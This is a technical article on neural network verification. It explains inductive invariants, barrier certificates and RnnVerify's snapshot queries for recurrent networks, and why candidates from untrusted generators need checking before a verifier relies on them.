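# Soundness of neural network verification when inductive invariants come from untrusted generators

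## What is an inductive invariant, and where does neural network verification need one?

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a neural network behaves as its designers require on every input it could receive. The field takes many of its methods from program verification, including the inductive invariant, which is a statement about the state of a system that holds at the start and that every step of the system preserves. If the statement also rules out every bad state, the system is safe however long it runs. Finding such a statement is hard, so researchers often generate candidates with a template search, a numerical solver, a trained network or a language model. These candidates can be wrong, so a proof that relies on one is only as reliable as the check of that candidate.

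### Queries about a single pass

A feed-forward network computes a function in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases), and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result. In verification work, that function is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Numbers go through the layers once, from input to output, and nothing carries over to the next use.

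Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, give an example small enough to work by hand. The network has one input x and two hidden units, and its output is ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x), so x = 4 gives 4. Suppose a designer wants the output to stay below 20 whenever x is at most 5. A verification query consists of a condition P on the input, the network N, and a condition Q on the output, which is the negation of what the designer wants. Here P is x ≤ 5 and Q is "the output is at least 20". The solver looks for an input that satisfies P and whose output satisfies Q, and answers SAT if one exists. In this case x = −10 gives exactly 20, so the answer is SAT and the property fails. If the designer narrows P to −5 ≤ x ≤ 5, the output never exceeds 10, so the answer is UNSAT and the property holds.

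An "unsatisfiable" result therefore means that the property holds. The field's annual competition uses the same convention. Under the rules that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a specification describes counterexamples, and a tool proves the property by showing that there are none. A realistic query comes from ACAS Xu, a benchmark based on aircraft collision avoidance, which Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) describe in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. The network receives five measurements of an approaching aircraft and picks one of five advisories. One of the nine original properties is that it never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and getting closer.

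A verifier is a program that decides such questions, and it may return true, false or unknown. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if the property holds whenever it returns true, and complete if it returns true whenever the property holds. Neither standard is worth much alone, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "true" is complete. Szász and colleagues also mention a heuristic search for counterexamples that returns true when it finds none. This search is complete, because there are no counterexamples to find when the property holds, but its "true" is not a proof. In the competition's scoring, a correct answer earns 10 points, an "unknown" earns none, and an incorrect answer loses 150.

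Single-pass queries with linear conditions on input and output are NP-complete, and the worst-case running time of every known exact method grows exponentially with the number of units. But the number of cases is finite. Each ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, so n units allow at most 2ⁿ patterns, and the network is a linear function within each pattern. A verifier could in principle check them all. The computation stops after a fixed number of layers, so one formula can describe all of it, and there is no next step in which an invariant would have to be preserved.

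### Systems that keep running

That changes once the result of one pass feeds into the next. This happens in recurrent networks, which keep numbers in memory between inputs. It also happens when a feed-forward network controls something such as a vehicle. The network reads the vehicle's state and chooses an action, the vehicle moves, and the network reads the new state. For a known number of steps, one can chain together that many copies of the network and ask a single-pass query about the chain. The chain grows in proportion to the number of steps, and no finite chain covers unlimited time.

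Both settings are transition systems. A transition system consists of a set of states, a condition Init that picks out the initial states, and a condition Next that relates each state to those that may follow it. A state is reachable if some run from an initial state arrives at it. The condition Safe holds of every state except the bad ones, and the aim is to show that every reachable state satisfies Safe. An inductive invariant for this purpose is a condition I on states that meets three requirements:

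- Initiation: Init ⇒ I. Every initial state satisfies I.
- Preservation: I ∧ Next ⇒ I′. If a state satisfies I, so does every state that may follow it. (I′ is the condition I applied to the next state.)
- Safety: I ⇒ Safe. No bad state satisfies I.

We can prove that these three requirements suffice by induction on the number of steps. A state reachable in zero steps is an initial state, so it satisfies I by initiation. Suppose every state reachable in k steps satisfies I. A state reachable in k + 1 steps follows some state reachable in k steps, so it satisfies I by preservation. Hence every reachable state satisfies I and, by the safety condition, Safe. The requirements each involve at most one step, but together they establish safety for any number of steps.

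In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Zhou and Tripakis (2023) illustrate this with a counter modulo 4. The state is an integer s that starts at 0, rises by 1 at each step, and returns to 0 after 3. Safe is the condition 0 ≤ s ≤ 3. The candidate invariant I, which is proposed but not yet checked, is the same condition. The initial state 0 satisfies it. From 0, 1 and 2 the counter moves to 1, 2 and 3, and from 3 it moves to 0, so preservation holds. The safety condition holds trivially because I and Safe are the same.

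Now suppose that the only bad state is 5 and the candidate is "s is not 5". The candidate holds in every reachable state, including the initial one, because the counter stays between 0 and 3. It also excludes the bad state. But it is not inductive, because state 4 satisfies it and the rule takes 4 to 5. Although 4 is unreachable, preservation must hold for every state that satisfies the candidate. Strengthening the candidate to 0 ≤ s ≤ 3 fixes the problem. A statement can therefore be true of every reachable state without being an inductive invariant, and a failed preservation check rules out the candidate but does not show that the system is unsafe.

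Candidates can also be too weak. The condition s ≥ 0 passes initiation and preservation, but it allows s = 7, so it cannot prove that the counter stays at or below 3.

Zhou and Tripakis also give a version in which a network controls the counter. The network reads s and outputs a number a. If a ≥ 0, the counter resets to 0; otherwise it goes up by 1. Either action keeps the counter in range when s is 0, 1 or 2, but only a reset does when s is 3. So 0 ≤ s ≤ 3 is still preserved exactly when the network's output at s = 3 is non-negative, which is an ordinary single-pass query. The inductive invariant thus reduces a question about runs of any length to one about a single evaluation of the network.

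### Barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions

Engineers who work with physical systems, whose states are vectors of real numbers, usually write their invariants as functions. A barrier certificate is a real-valued function B of the state whose sign separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, state the conditions for a system that moves in discrete steps, with a network choosing each action. For some constant λ between 0 and 1:

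- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x;
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x;
- B(x′) ≤ λ·B(x) for every x that is not unsafe, where x′ is the state that follows x.

These conditions make the set of states with B(x) ≤ 0 an inductive invariant. The set contains all the initial states and no unsafe ones. If x is in the set, it is not unsafe, so the third condition bounds B(x′) by λ·B(x), which is at most zero, and x′ is therefore in the set too. The choice of λ can determine whether a function is a barrier certificate. Take the counter again, with only the non-negative integers as states and everything above 3 unsafe, and let B(s) = s − 3. With λ = 0, B is a barrier certificate, because every safe state leads to a state where B is at most zero. With λ = 1, B may never increase, so it fails at the first step, where it rises from −3 to −2.

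In continuous time there is no next state, so the third condition instead constrains the rate at which B changes along the motion. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) gives two versions. One requires the rate to be at most zero everywhere. The other requires this only where B is zero, which is not sufficient as stated, contrary to the paper's first theorem. Suppose a point moves right along a line at constant speed 1, starting at −1, with everything from 1 upwards unsafe, and let B(x) = x³. B is negative at the start and positive on the unsafe set. Its rate of change is 3x², which is 0 at x = 0, the only place where B is zero, so the condition holds. Yet the point passes through 0 and reaches the unsafe set. Requiring the rate to be strictly negative wherever B is zero makes the condition sufficient, and *Learning Safe Neural Network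 Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) adopts that form.

A Lyapunov function instead proves that a system settles. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) defines it as a function V that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and never increases along a run. The equilibrium is then stable, meaning that runs which start near it stay near it. If V strictly decreases away from the equilibrium, runs also converge to it. A run that enters the region V(x) ≤ c, for any constant c, can never leave it. Each such region is therefore an invariant set, so one Lyapunov function supplies a whole family of barrier functions. For example, if the motion obeys ẋ = −x (the speed towards 0 equals the distance from it), V(x) = x² is a Lyapunov function. If runs start within distance 1 of the origin and the unsafe states lie at distance 2 or more, x² − 1 is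 a barrier certificate.

A neural network can be part of the system under verification, like the controller that resets the counter, while the invariant is an ordinary formula. The network can also be the invariant itself. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) covers functions B that are ReLU networks, where the obligations concern the shape of the region that the network defines. Lv and colleagues use one network to control the system and another to certify that control.

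### Why people guess, and what they then have to trust

No algorithm can return, for every transition system, either an invariant or a proof that the system is unsafe. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether a system controlled by a ReLU network reaches a given set of states. They build a network that carries out one instruction of a two-counter machine, a primitive computer that can only increment a counter, decrement it, or jump if it is zero. Running the control loop then runs the machine, and whether such a machine halts is undecidable. Simplifying the physics does not help, because the controlled object in this construction only stores the network's output. The network itself needs only three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers.

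In one sense a safe system always has an invariant, namely the set of its reachable states. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) similarly states that, in discrete time, a barrier certificate exists exactly when the system is safe. The difficulty is writing one down. Shoham (2018), in *Undecidability of Inferring Linear Integer Invariants*, gives a short program that is safe but has no invariant in the language of linear integer arithmetic, where formulas may add variables but not multiply them. From a positive integer x, the program computes y₁ = x² by repeated addition in one loop, then y₂ = 2x² in a second loop, and finally asserts that y₂ = 2y₁. Between the loops it can be in any state where x is positive and y₁ = x², such as x = 2, y₁ = 4 or x = 4, y₁ = 16. A linear formula describes a finite number of convex regions, so one region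 must contain two such states with even x, and therefore also the integer point halfway between them. For the two states above, that point is x = 3, y₁ = 10, with six rounds of the second loop still to run. Those rounds give y₂ = 18, but the assertion requires 20. Every linear formula that covers the reachable states therefore also includes a state that leads to failure. Shoham also proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a linear invariant exists.

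Once somebody has written down a candidate invariant, checking it means deciding whether the three conditions hold. These are definite logical statements, called obligations, and each involves at most one step of the system. A person can check them for the counter in a minute. Larger systems need a neural network verifier or an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers and other data can be satisfied. Prajna and Jadbabaie warn that even confirming a given barrier certificate is hard in general, and *Bounded Quantifier Instantiation for Checking Inductive Invariants* (2017) shows that checking a candidate is undecidable when the formulas come from a rich enough logic. For linear conditions and a ReLU network, though, each check is a bounded search, as in single-pass verification.

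The work is therefore usually split between a generator, which can propose a candidate by any method, and a checker, which decides whether the candidate meets the required conditions without relying on the generator's claims. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a typical arrangement in which a network is trained on sample runs of the system and then checked by an SMT solver that has the system's full mathematical description. The samples are used only to find a candidate invariant, so the proof doesn't depend on them. If the checker finds a state that violates a condition, it can return that state to the learner for another attempt, and the learn-and-check loop repeats.

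With this arrangement, an unreliable generator can only waste time, but the checker must be reliable. It belongs to the trusted base, the programs, definitions and assumptions that must be right for a verified result to be true. The trusted base also includes the formulas for Init, Next and Safe, since a correct proof about the wrong system doesn't show that the intended system is safe. It includes the theorem that links the obligations to safety, since even a perfect checker for Prajna and Jadbabaie's weaker condition would have accepted x³. It also includes the assumption that the deployed network matches the one in the proof. Szász and colleagues point out that verifiers reason about exact real numbers while deployed networks compute with rounded ones, and that 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 1 in double precision and 0 in single.

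## What goes wrong when a verifier assumes an invariant it has not checked?

A verifier that assumes a false invariant can exclude real runs of a system from its search and then report that no run violates the specification. For example, the method Jacoby and colleagues developed for recurrent networks uses the invariant in one query and checks it in another. If only the first query is run, a false invariant can produce the same result as a valid proof.

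### From unrolling to the snapshot query

The paper's running example is a recurrent network with a single memory unit, which holds one number between steps. At each step the network reads a number x, adds the stored value m, and outputs v = max(0, m + x). It then stores v as the new m. The memory starts at 0, so the inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 produce the outputs 0.5, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose every input lies between −3 and 3 and the network runs for five steps. Each step can add at most 3, so the output never exceeds 15.

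*Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) uses the older way to verify a recurrent network, called unrolling. This method chains together one copy of the network per step and gives the result to an ordinary feed-forward verifier, so it needs no invariant. The drawback is that unrolling a network with n memory units for t steps adds (t − 1)·n units, each of which can double the number of cases to check.

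Jacoby and colleagues avoid the copies with a snapshot query, which covers one step at an unknown time. They keep a single copy of the network and replace each memory unit with an ordinary input, which the solver can set to any value that the candidate invariant allows. They also add an input t for the time step, so that the invariant can bound the memory as a function of time. For the toy network, the solver checks whether the output can be 16 or more for any x between −3 and 3, any t between 1 and 5 and any m ≤ 3(t − 1). The largest possible output is 12 + 3 = 15, so the answer is UNSAT and the output stays below 16. The snapshot network has one more node than the original, however many time steps t ranges over. The solver treats t as a real number and so also considers times such as 2.5, when no step happens, but this can only add counterexamples.

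The paper states without proof that this replacement is sound if the bound is an invariant, meaning that an UNSAT snapshot query then implies an UNSAT original query. The proof is short. Suppose a real run breaks the property at step t, where the variables have values x and m. If the bound is an invariant, m obeys it, so t, x and m satisfy the snapshot query and the answer must be SAT. An UNSAT answer therefore rules out every such run. But if the bound is not an invariant, m may lie above it, and the query then excludes the values that would have exposed the failure.

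### A false bound that "proves" a false claim

Suppose a generator proposes m ≤ t − 1 for the toy network, and the designer wants the output to stay below 10. Over five steps this bound limits m to 4, so the output in the snapshot query is at most 4 + 3 = 7. The solver correctly reports that no allowed values give an output of 10 or more. A verifier that trusted the bound would then report that the property holds. But five inputs of 3 produce outputs of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. Before the fourth step the memory holds 9, while the bound allows at most 3, so the query did not cover this run.

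The preservation check finds the mistake with a second query on the same snapshot network. The network's output v becomes the memory at step t + 1, where the bound requires v ≤ t. The solver therefore searches for values with m ≤ t − 1 and v > t. It finds t = 1, m = 0, x = 3, which gives v = 3 when the bound allows at most 1. The query is SAT, so the verifier rejects the candidate.

The bound m ≤ 3(t − 1) passes the same check. If m is at most 3(t − 1) and x is at most 3, then m + x is at most 3t, which is what the bound requires at the next step. This bound proves that the output stays below 16, but not that it stays below 10, because it allows t = 4, m = 9 and x = 3, which the network reaches and which give an output of 12.

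Each of the three conditions from the previous section is needed to block the false claim that the output stays below 10. For every condition there is a candidate that fails it and passes the other two:

| Candidate | Initiation | Preservation | Safety (output below 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| m ≤ t − 1 | passes | fails | passes |
| "false" | fails | passes | passes |
| m ≤ 3(t − 1) | passes | passes | fails |

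No state satisfies the candidate "false". Preservation and safety only make claims about states that satisfy the candidate, so both hold trivially. Adding "false" to a snapshot query makes the query UNSAT whatever the property is, so a verifier that skipped initiation would certify any property. Contradictory bounds, such as m ≥ 5 and m ≤ 3, have the same effect. Jacoby and colleagues use bounds of the form α(t − 1), where the slope α is a constant. Initiation always holds for these bounds because they equal 0 at t = 1, when the memory is also 0.

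Initiation is easy to forget because it usually looks obvious. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) gives a procedure for proving that an agent with a recurrent network keeps its environment inside a set C forever. As printed, the procedure ends by testing whether the agent's possible actions always lead from C back into C, but it does not test whether the environment starts in C. An environment that starts outside C and never moves would pass, although the property fails from the beginning. The paper is a three-page extended abstract and may leave the starting condition implicit, but a verifier that implemented the steps as printed would be unsound.

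### Bounds that depend on each other

Most recurrent layers have several memory units, and each unit can affect all the others. Jacoby and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two units:

- v₁ = max(0, m₁ + m₂ − x)
- v₂ = max(0, −m₁ + m₂ + x)

Inputs again lie between −3 and 3, and the network runs for three steps. Suppose the candidate bounds are 0 ≤ m₁ ≤ 8(t − 1) and m₂ = 0. The upper bound on m₁ appears to pass its check, since v₁ is at most 8(t − 1) + 0 + 3, which is less than 8t. But this argument assumes m₂ = 0, which is false because a first input of 3 gives v₂ = 3.

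The natural repair is to loosen the bound on m₂. The paper raises its slope to 2 and states that the bound on m₁ then no longer follows. The arithmetic is slightly off, because at t = 3 the new bounds allow v₁ to reach 16 + 4 + 3 = 23, still within the limit of 24. A slope of 2 is also too small for m₂ itself, because v₂ can be 3 after one step. A slope of 3 is enough for m₂, and the bound on m₁ then does fail, because v₁ could reach 16 + 6 + 3 = 25 at t = 3. Raising the slope for m₁ from 8 to 9 makes both bounds pass.

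In this example, m₁ does stay below 8(t − 1) for the three steps, so the faulty argument happened to reach a true conclusion, but it can also reach a false one. If the network runs for five steps and the verifier still assumes m₂ = 0, the proposed bound m₁ ≤ 3(t − 1) seems to pass the check, since 3(t − 1) + 0 + 3 = 3t. But the inputs 3, 3, −3, −3 give v₁ the values 0, 0, 9 and 15, and 15 exceeds the bound of 12 after four steps.

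The verifier can avoid this problem by treating all the bounds as a single invariant. It may assume every bound at step t, provided that it then proves every bound at step t + 1. This is not circular, because the assumptions concern an earlier step than the conclusions and all the bounds hold at the start. The reasoning fails if the verifier keeps a bound whose proof relied on another bound that has since failed or changed. After changing one slope, the verifier must recheck every bound that depended on the old value.

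### Why a false "safe" is harder to catch than a false "unsafe"

If a verifier reports that a network is unsafe and supplies a sequence of inputs as evidence, anyone can run the network on those inputs and, if no safety violation occurs, conclude that the report was false.

A SAT answer to a snapshot query does not prove that the network can fail. It gives values for t, m and x but no inputs that would bring the memory to m, and there may be no such inputs. For instance, m ≤ 4(t − 1) is a true invariant of the toy network but looser than necessary. With this bound, the solver can reach an output of 19 by choosing t = 5, m = 16 and x = 3, although the real memory never exceeds 12. Jacoby and colleagues therefore respond to a SAT answer by trying a tighter bound rather than reporting a failure of the network.

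A "safe" answer is a claim about every possible run and comes with no example input to check, so testing can expose a false one only by hitting a bad run. For example, the claim that the toy network stays below 10 is false, but if a tester draws each of the five inputs uniformly at random between −3 and 3, only about one run in 260 reaches 10. The toy network reads one number per step, while the speaker-recognition networks that Jacoby and colleagues verified read 40 numbers per step for up to 20 steps. Failures there could be far rarer, and a designer who already has a "proof" has less reason to look for them. The practical way to catch a false "safe" is to check the invariant used to prove it.

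### Why it does not matter where the candidate came from

If a candidate invariant passes initiation, preservation and safety, the system is safe, even if the candidate was a random guess. The induction proof in the previous section doesn't depend on where the candidate came from. A bad generator therefore can't make the verifier certify a false claim, as long as the checker answers correctly.

Checking candidate invariants can take a lot of computation, because each rejected candidate requires at least one solver call. If the generator never proposes an adequate invariant, the verifier fails to prove a property that is true, so the method loses completeness.

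Strict checking can also reject true bounds, as it did with "s is not 5" for the counter. The appendix to Jacoby and colleagues' paper contains another example, which they seem not to have noticed. They add a second layer to the toy network, with a memory unit that accumulates the first unit's outputs. To show that the final output stays below 60 for five steps, they propose the bound 9(t − 1) for the second unit's memory and justify it by adding up the largest possible contributions over all five steps. The bound is true. If all the weights are 1, as this sum implies, the memory before each of the five steps is at most 0, 3, 9, 18 and 30, and the bound allows 0, 9, 18, 27 and 36.

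Yet the bound m ≤ 9(t − 1) fails preservation. At t = 4 it allows a memory of 27, and the first layer can add 12, giving 39, which exceeds the 36 allowed at the next step. The real memory at t = 4 is at most 18. The smallest slope that passes the check at all four transitions is 12. With that slope, the memory before step five could be 48, and adding 15 gives an output of 63. So no bound of this form both passes the check and proves "below 60", even though the real output never exceeds 45. A verifier that accepted 9(t − 1) unchecked would be right in this case, but it would also accept m ≤ t − 1 on the smaller network and certify the false claim about 10.

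### How RnnVerify finds its bounds

Jacoby and colleagues built RnnVerify, which generates candidate invariants from a template and sends them to Marabou, an existing verifier for feed-forward networks. The template bounds each memory unit above and below by a slope times (t − 1). These linear bounds are restrictive, but most feed-forward verifiers can handle them directly.

For a single memory unit, the paper describes a binary search for the upper slope. The search starts with a wide range and tries the midpoint. If the bound fails preservation it is too tight, so the search moves to larger slopes. If the bound passes but the snapshot query is SAT, it is too loose to prove the property, and the search moves to smaller ones. On the toy network, with slopes from −8 to 8 and the property "below 16", the search goes as follows:

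1. Slope 0 fails preservation, because one input of 3 already breaks it.
2. Slope 4 passes, but it allows an output of 19.
3. Slope 2 fails preservation.
4. Slope 3 passes and limits the output to 15, which proves the property.

For the property "below 10", the search would approach 3 from both sides and then stop without an answer. The property is false in this case, but the search's failure doesn't show that.

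Binary search works because there is only one slope to adjust. With several memory units in a layer, tightening one bound can break another, and it is unclear which slope to change. RnnVerify therefore encodes the conditions on all the slopes as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, those variables record which ReLU units are active. The solver either returns slopes that satisfy the constraints or reports that none exist, and RnnVerify can also have it make the bounds as tight as possible. If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, RnnVerify adds constraints that force tighter slopes and solves again.

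The program has to include every time step, which could make it slow for long sequences. But it covers only one layer at a time, and it was never the bottleneck in the experiments. If it did become one, Jacoby and colleagues suggest including only some of the time steps. The solver might then return slopes that are wrong at the omitted steps, but the preservation check would reject them. A less reliable generator is acceptable because soundness doesn't depend on it. Jacoby and colleagues also describe a simpler generator that changes one slope at a time, which took less computation to run but usually needed more attempts.

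For the main experiment, they trained six speaker-recognition networks of about 220 neurons each, with two to eight memory units per recurrent layer. They tested each network on 25 voice inputs at every sequence length from 2 to 20, which gives 2,850 queries. Each query checked whether changing every input number by at most 0.01 could make the second-most likely speaker overtake the first. A proof therefore rules out a mistake in favour of that second speaker, but does not cover the other 18.

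RnnVerify proved 1,919 of the queries, or 67 per cent. The other 931 were inconclusive, because either the network was vulnerable or the linear bounds were too loose. The median query took 5.39 seconds and the slowest took 5,701. Checking the candidate invariants took 85 per cent of the tool's running time, so anyone who wanted a faster verifier would be tempted to drop this check, even though soundness depends on it.

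RnnVerify proved all 25 queries at every length for the two networks with two memory units in each recurrent layer. For the network with eight units in one layer, it proved all 25 at length 2, five at length 3, and only two at each length from 4 onwards. Jacoby and colleagues attribute this decline to the template, since a linear bound keeps growing while the values in the network usually don't.

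They also compared RnnVerify with the unrolling tool of Akintunde and colleagues, on a smaller network that the older tool could read. Both tools proved every query, but unrolling's running time rose much faster with sequence length. At 180 steps, RnnVerify finished in 2.5 seconds, and the unrolling tool had not finished after 24 hours.

### Other work on recurrent networks

Later methods mostly build the check into the search for an invariant, so no separate program examines the result. An early example is *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis* (2020), in which Zhang, Shinn and colleagues studied small networks trained to judge whether dots on a screen drift left or right over 110 time steps. Their algorithm starts with a polytope (a region with flat sides) of memory states and computes where one step of the network takes it. If the result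 lies inside the polytope, the polytope is inductive. If not, the algorithm enlarges the polytope to include the result and tries again, giving up if the region grows into unsafe states. The starting region is always included, so the construction covers all three conditions. The invariant method settled 27 of 30 queries within the time limit, compared with 23 when the algorithm only followed the polytopes forward step by step. The containment test relies on numerical software, whose rounding errors Zhang and colleagues believe are insignificant.

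Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, search for invariants from two directions. One search starts with the initial states and keeps adding their successors until no new states appear. The other starts with all conceivable states and repeatedly applies the system's rule until every remaining state is acceptable. They used this approach to prove that a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart indefinitely under a piecewise-linear approximation of the physics.

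The paper's theorem requires every state in the invariant to satisfy the property, but the loop in the printed algorithm tests only states reached after one or more steps, not the initial states. The algorithm would therefore return "True" for a system that starts in a bad state, moves to a good one and stays there, even though the paper defines "always" to include the starting moment. Querying the initial states once before the loop would fix this. A separate checker that tested all three conditions on the finished invariant would also catch the error, even if nobody had noticed the flaw in the search.

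*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents RNN-ProVe, which uses a trained classifier to predict which memory states a network can reach. The classifier serves the same purpose as the invariant in the snapshot query, but there is no proof that it includes every reachable state. RNN-ProVe therefore estimates how often bad behaviour occurs, with a stated level of confidence, rather than proving that it never occurs. Its guarantee depends on the classifier's accuracy and on how well the training runs covered the possible histories.

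Other researchers avoid invariants by verifying only a limited number of time steps. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) still unrolls the network to track disturbances over a fixed horizon. In most such methods, approximation errors pass through the network's memory and accumulate. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) reduces this error by splitting the range of values at the time steps that matter most.

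An example from Hosseini and colleagues shows how quickly the errors build up. Their network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and computes z = max(0, y₁ − y₂ + previous z), where y₁ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) and y₂ = x₁ + x₂. Bounding y₁ and y₂ separately gives y₁ a maximum of 1 and y₂ a minimum of 0, so the upper bound on z rises by 1 at every step. But y₁ never exceeds y₂, so z stays at 0. The condition z = 0 is an inductive invariant, and a single preservation check proves it for any number of steps.

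## Which suggestions from an untrusted generator need checking?

An invariant is only one of the things that a generator can supply to a verifier. A heuristic or a trained network can also choose which case the verifier examines next, set a number in a formula, or write a rule that the verifier applies to every layer of a certain type. How much checking a suggestion needs depends on the harm a bad one can do:

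| Suggestion | What a bad one causes | Check needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which case to split next | A slower proof, or none | None, if the cases cover every input |
| A slope or multiplier in a bounding formula | A looser bound | At most a range check |
| A fact about one network | A false proof | A proof for that network and input region |
| A bounding rule for a type of layer | False proofs about many networks | One proof that covers all of them |

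### Which case to examine next

Many verifiers use branch and bound. They compute an approximate bound on the output and, if it is too loose to settle the question, split the problem into cases and compute a bound for each.

Suppose the designer of the earlier network, which outputs ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x) for x between −5 and 5, wants the output to stay below 12. If the verifier bounds each unit separately, both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) can be as large as 5, so the bound on the output is 15, which is inconclusive. The verifier then splits at x = 0. When x ≥ 0, the second unit is zero and the output is at most 5. When x < 0, the first unit is zero and the output is at most 10. Both cases stay below 12, so the property holds.

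Splitting is sound in any order because every input belongs to one of the cases and each case has its own proof. If a bad heuristic splits at x = 3 instead, the case from −5 to 3 has a bound of 3 + 10 = 13, and the verifier must split it again at 0. It then needs five bounds instead of three but reaches the same answer.

A bad heuristic could split at 4.9, then 4.99, then 4.999, and never split the difficult case below 4.9. The verifier would run forever, so it would be incomplete, but still sound. Splitting on whether a ReLU's input is negative avoids this problem, because a network has finitely many units and the analysis is exact once the verifier has split them all. There may still be exponentially many cases, so verifiers rely heavily on heuristics to choose the next split. In an early example of a learned heuristic, Lu and Kumar trained a graph neural network to make this choice.

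Suggestions can also come from an earlier proof. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that verifies a slightly modified network by starting from the final cases of the original network's proof. In a worked example with four ReLU units, the original proof needed nine bounds. The proof for the modified network needed five when it started from those cases, and three after IVAN also reordered and pruned the splits. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as verification from scratch on image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on ACAS Xu.

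IVAN reuses the splits but recomputes the bounds on the new network. If it also reused the old result that a case was safe, it would be relying on a proof about a different network. A generator must not be able to drop cases either. If the verifier in the first example skipped x < 0 on a generator's advice, it would conclude that the output never exceeds 5, although x = −5 gives 10.

### Numbers that cannot make a bound false

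Verifiers often replace a ReLU with straight lines that lie above or below it. The lower bound ReLU(x) ≥ a·x holds for every slope a between 0 and 1. If x ≥ 0, then ReLU(x) = x, which is at least a·x because a is at most 1. If x < 0, then ReLU(x) = 0, while a·x is zero or negative because a is at least 0. Outside that range the bound can fail. For example, a = 1.2 and x = 1 would require 1 ≥ 1.2. So a verifier can accept slopes from any source if it checks that they lie between 0 and 1.

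The choice of slope a still affects how tight the bound is. Consider the output ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) for x between −1 and 1, whose true maximum is 0. On this range, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, the line that joins the two ends of its graph, and ReLU(2x) is at least 2a·x. The output is therefore at most 1/2 + (1/2 − 2a)x, whose largest value is 1/2 + |1/2 − 2a|. A slope of 1 gives a bound of 2, a slope of 0 gives 1, and a slope of 1/4 gives 1/2, all of which are valid.

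Some parameters don't even need a range check. Suppose the verifier needs the maximum of ReLU(x) − x for x between −1 and 2, which is 1, at x = −1. Write z for the output of the ReLU, and let z take any value from 0 to 2, whatever x is. To discourage values that don't match, add λ·(z − ReLU(x)) to the quantity being maximised, where λ is any number. The new problem is to maximise

(1 + λ)·z − x − λ·ReLU(x).

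In the real network z equals ReLU(x), so the added term is zero and the value is unchanged. The new problem includes all these real cases and some impossible ones, so its maximum can't be lower than the true maximum. This is called weak duality, and λ is a dual variable. The new problem is easier because the verifier can choose z and x separately. The bound is 5 when λ is 1, 3 when λ is 0, 1 when λ is −1, and 2 when λ is −2. No value of λ gives a bound below 1.

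Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) used this property in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* to let a neural network choose the dual variables. One network classifies images, and a second takes the first one's internal values as input and predicts a λ for each constraint. The researchers trained the two together, so that the first became easier to verify while the second learned to produce tighter bounds. Earlier methods solved an optimisation problem for every training example, whereas here computing a bound takes little more than a pass through the second network.

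Dvijotham and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they say that this would not work if the dual variables had to satisfy constraints of their own, as they did in an earlier method. Their reason is that a network's outputs are only approximate, but a program can easily force a number into the range from 0 to 1. It is harder to make hundreds of predicted numbers satisfy a set of equations exactly.

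The rest of the calculation must still be right. The example used the fact that x can be as low as −1. If x were the input to a hidden unit and the verifier wrongly assumed that x ≥ 0, then λ = −1 would give a bound of 0, below the true maximum of 1. Dvijotham and colleagues avoid this by computing the limits for each layer from those of the layer before. The verifier must also not underestimate the maximum of the new problem. Dvijotham and colleagues suggest that for some activation functions one could, in the worst case, find this maximum by trying points on a grid. But the true maximum may lie between two grid points, so this method is sound only if the verifier adds a margin to allow for that.

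### Facts about one network

Other suggestions are claims about a particular network that can be true or false, such as "this unit's input never exceeds 2", "these two units are never active together" or an inductive invariant. A false claim can exclude real behaviour from the verifier's search, as the bound m ≤ t − 1 did for the recurrent network.

For the network with output ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x), a generator might propose the lemma that the two units are never both positive. This lemma is true and reduces the bound on the output from 15 to 10 without any splitting. The generator might also propose that the second unit is always zero, which is false and would reduce the bound to 5. The verifier can't tell from the form of the two statements which one is true, so it has to use a solver to check whether x and −x can both be positive, and whether −x can be positive at all.

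The verifier must check a suggested fact again whenever the network's weights change or the designer allows a wider range of inputs. Each check is itself a verification query, so a suggested fact saves time only if proving and using it is easier than answering the original query directly.

### Rules for a type of layer

Verifiers also contain general rules for computing the bounds after a layer from the bounds before it. A mistake in one of these rules can produce false proofs about any network with that kind of layer. But the rule is the same each time, so one proof that it is sound can cover all its uses.

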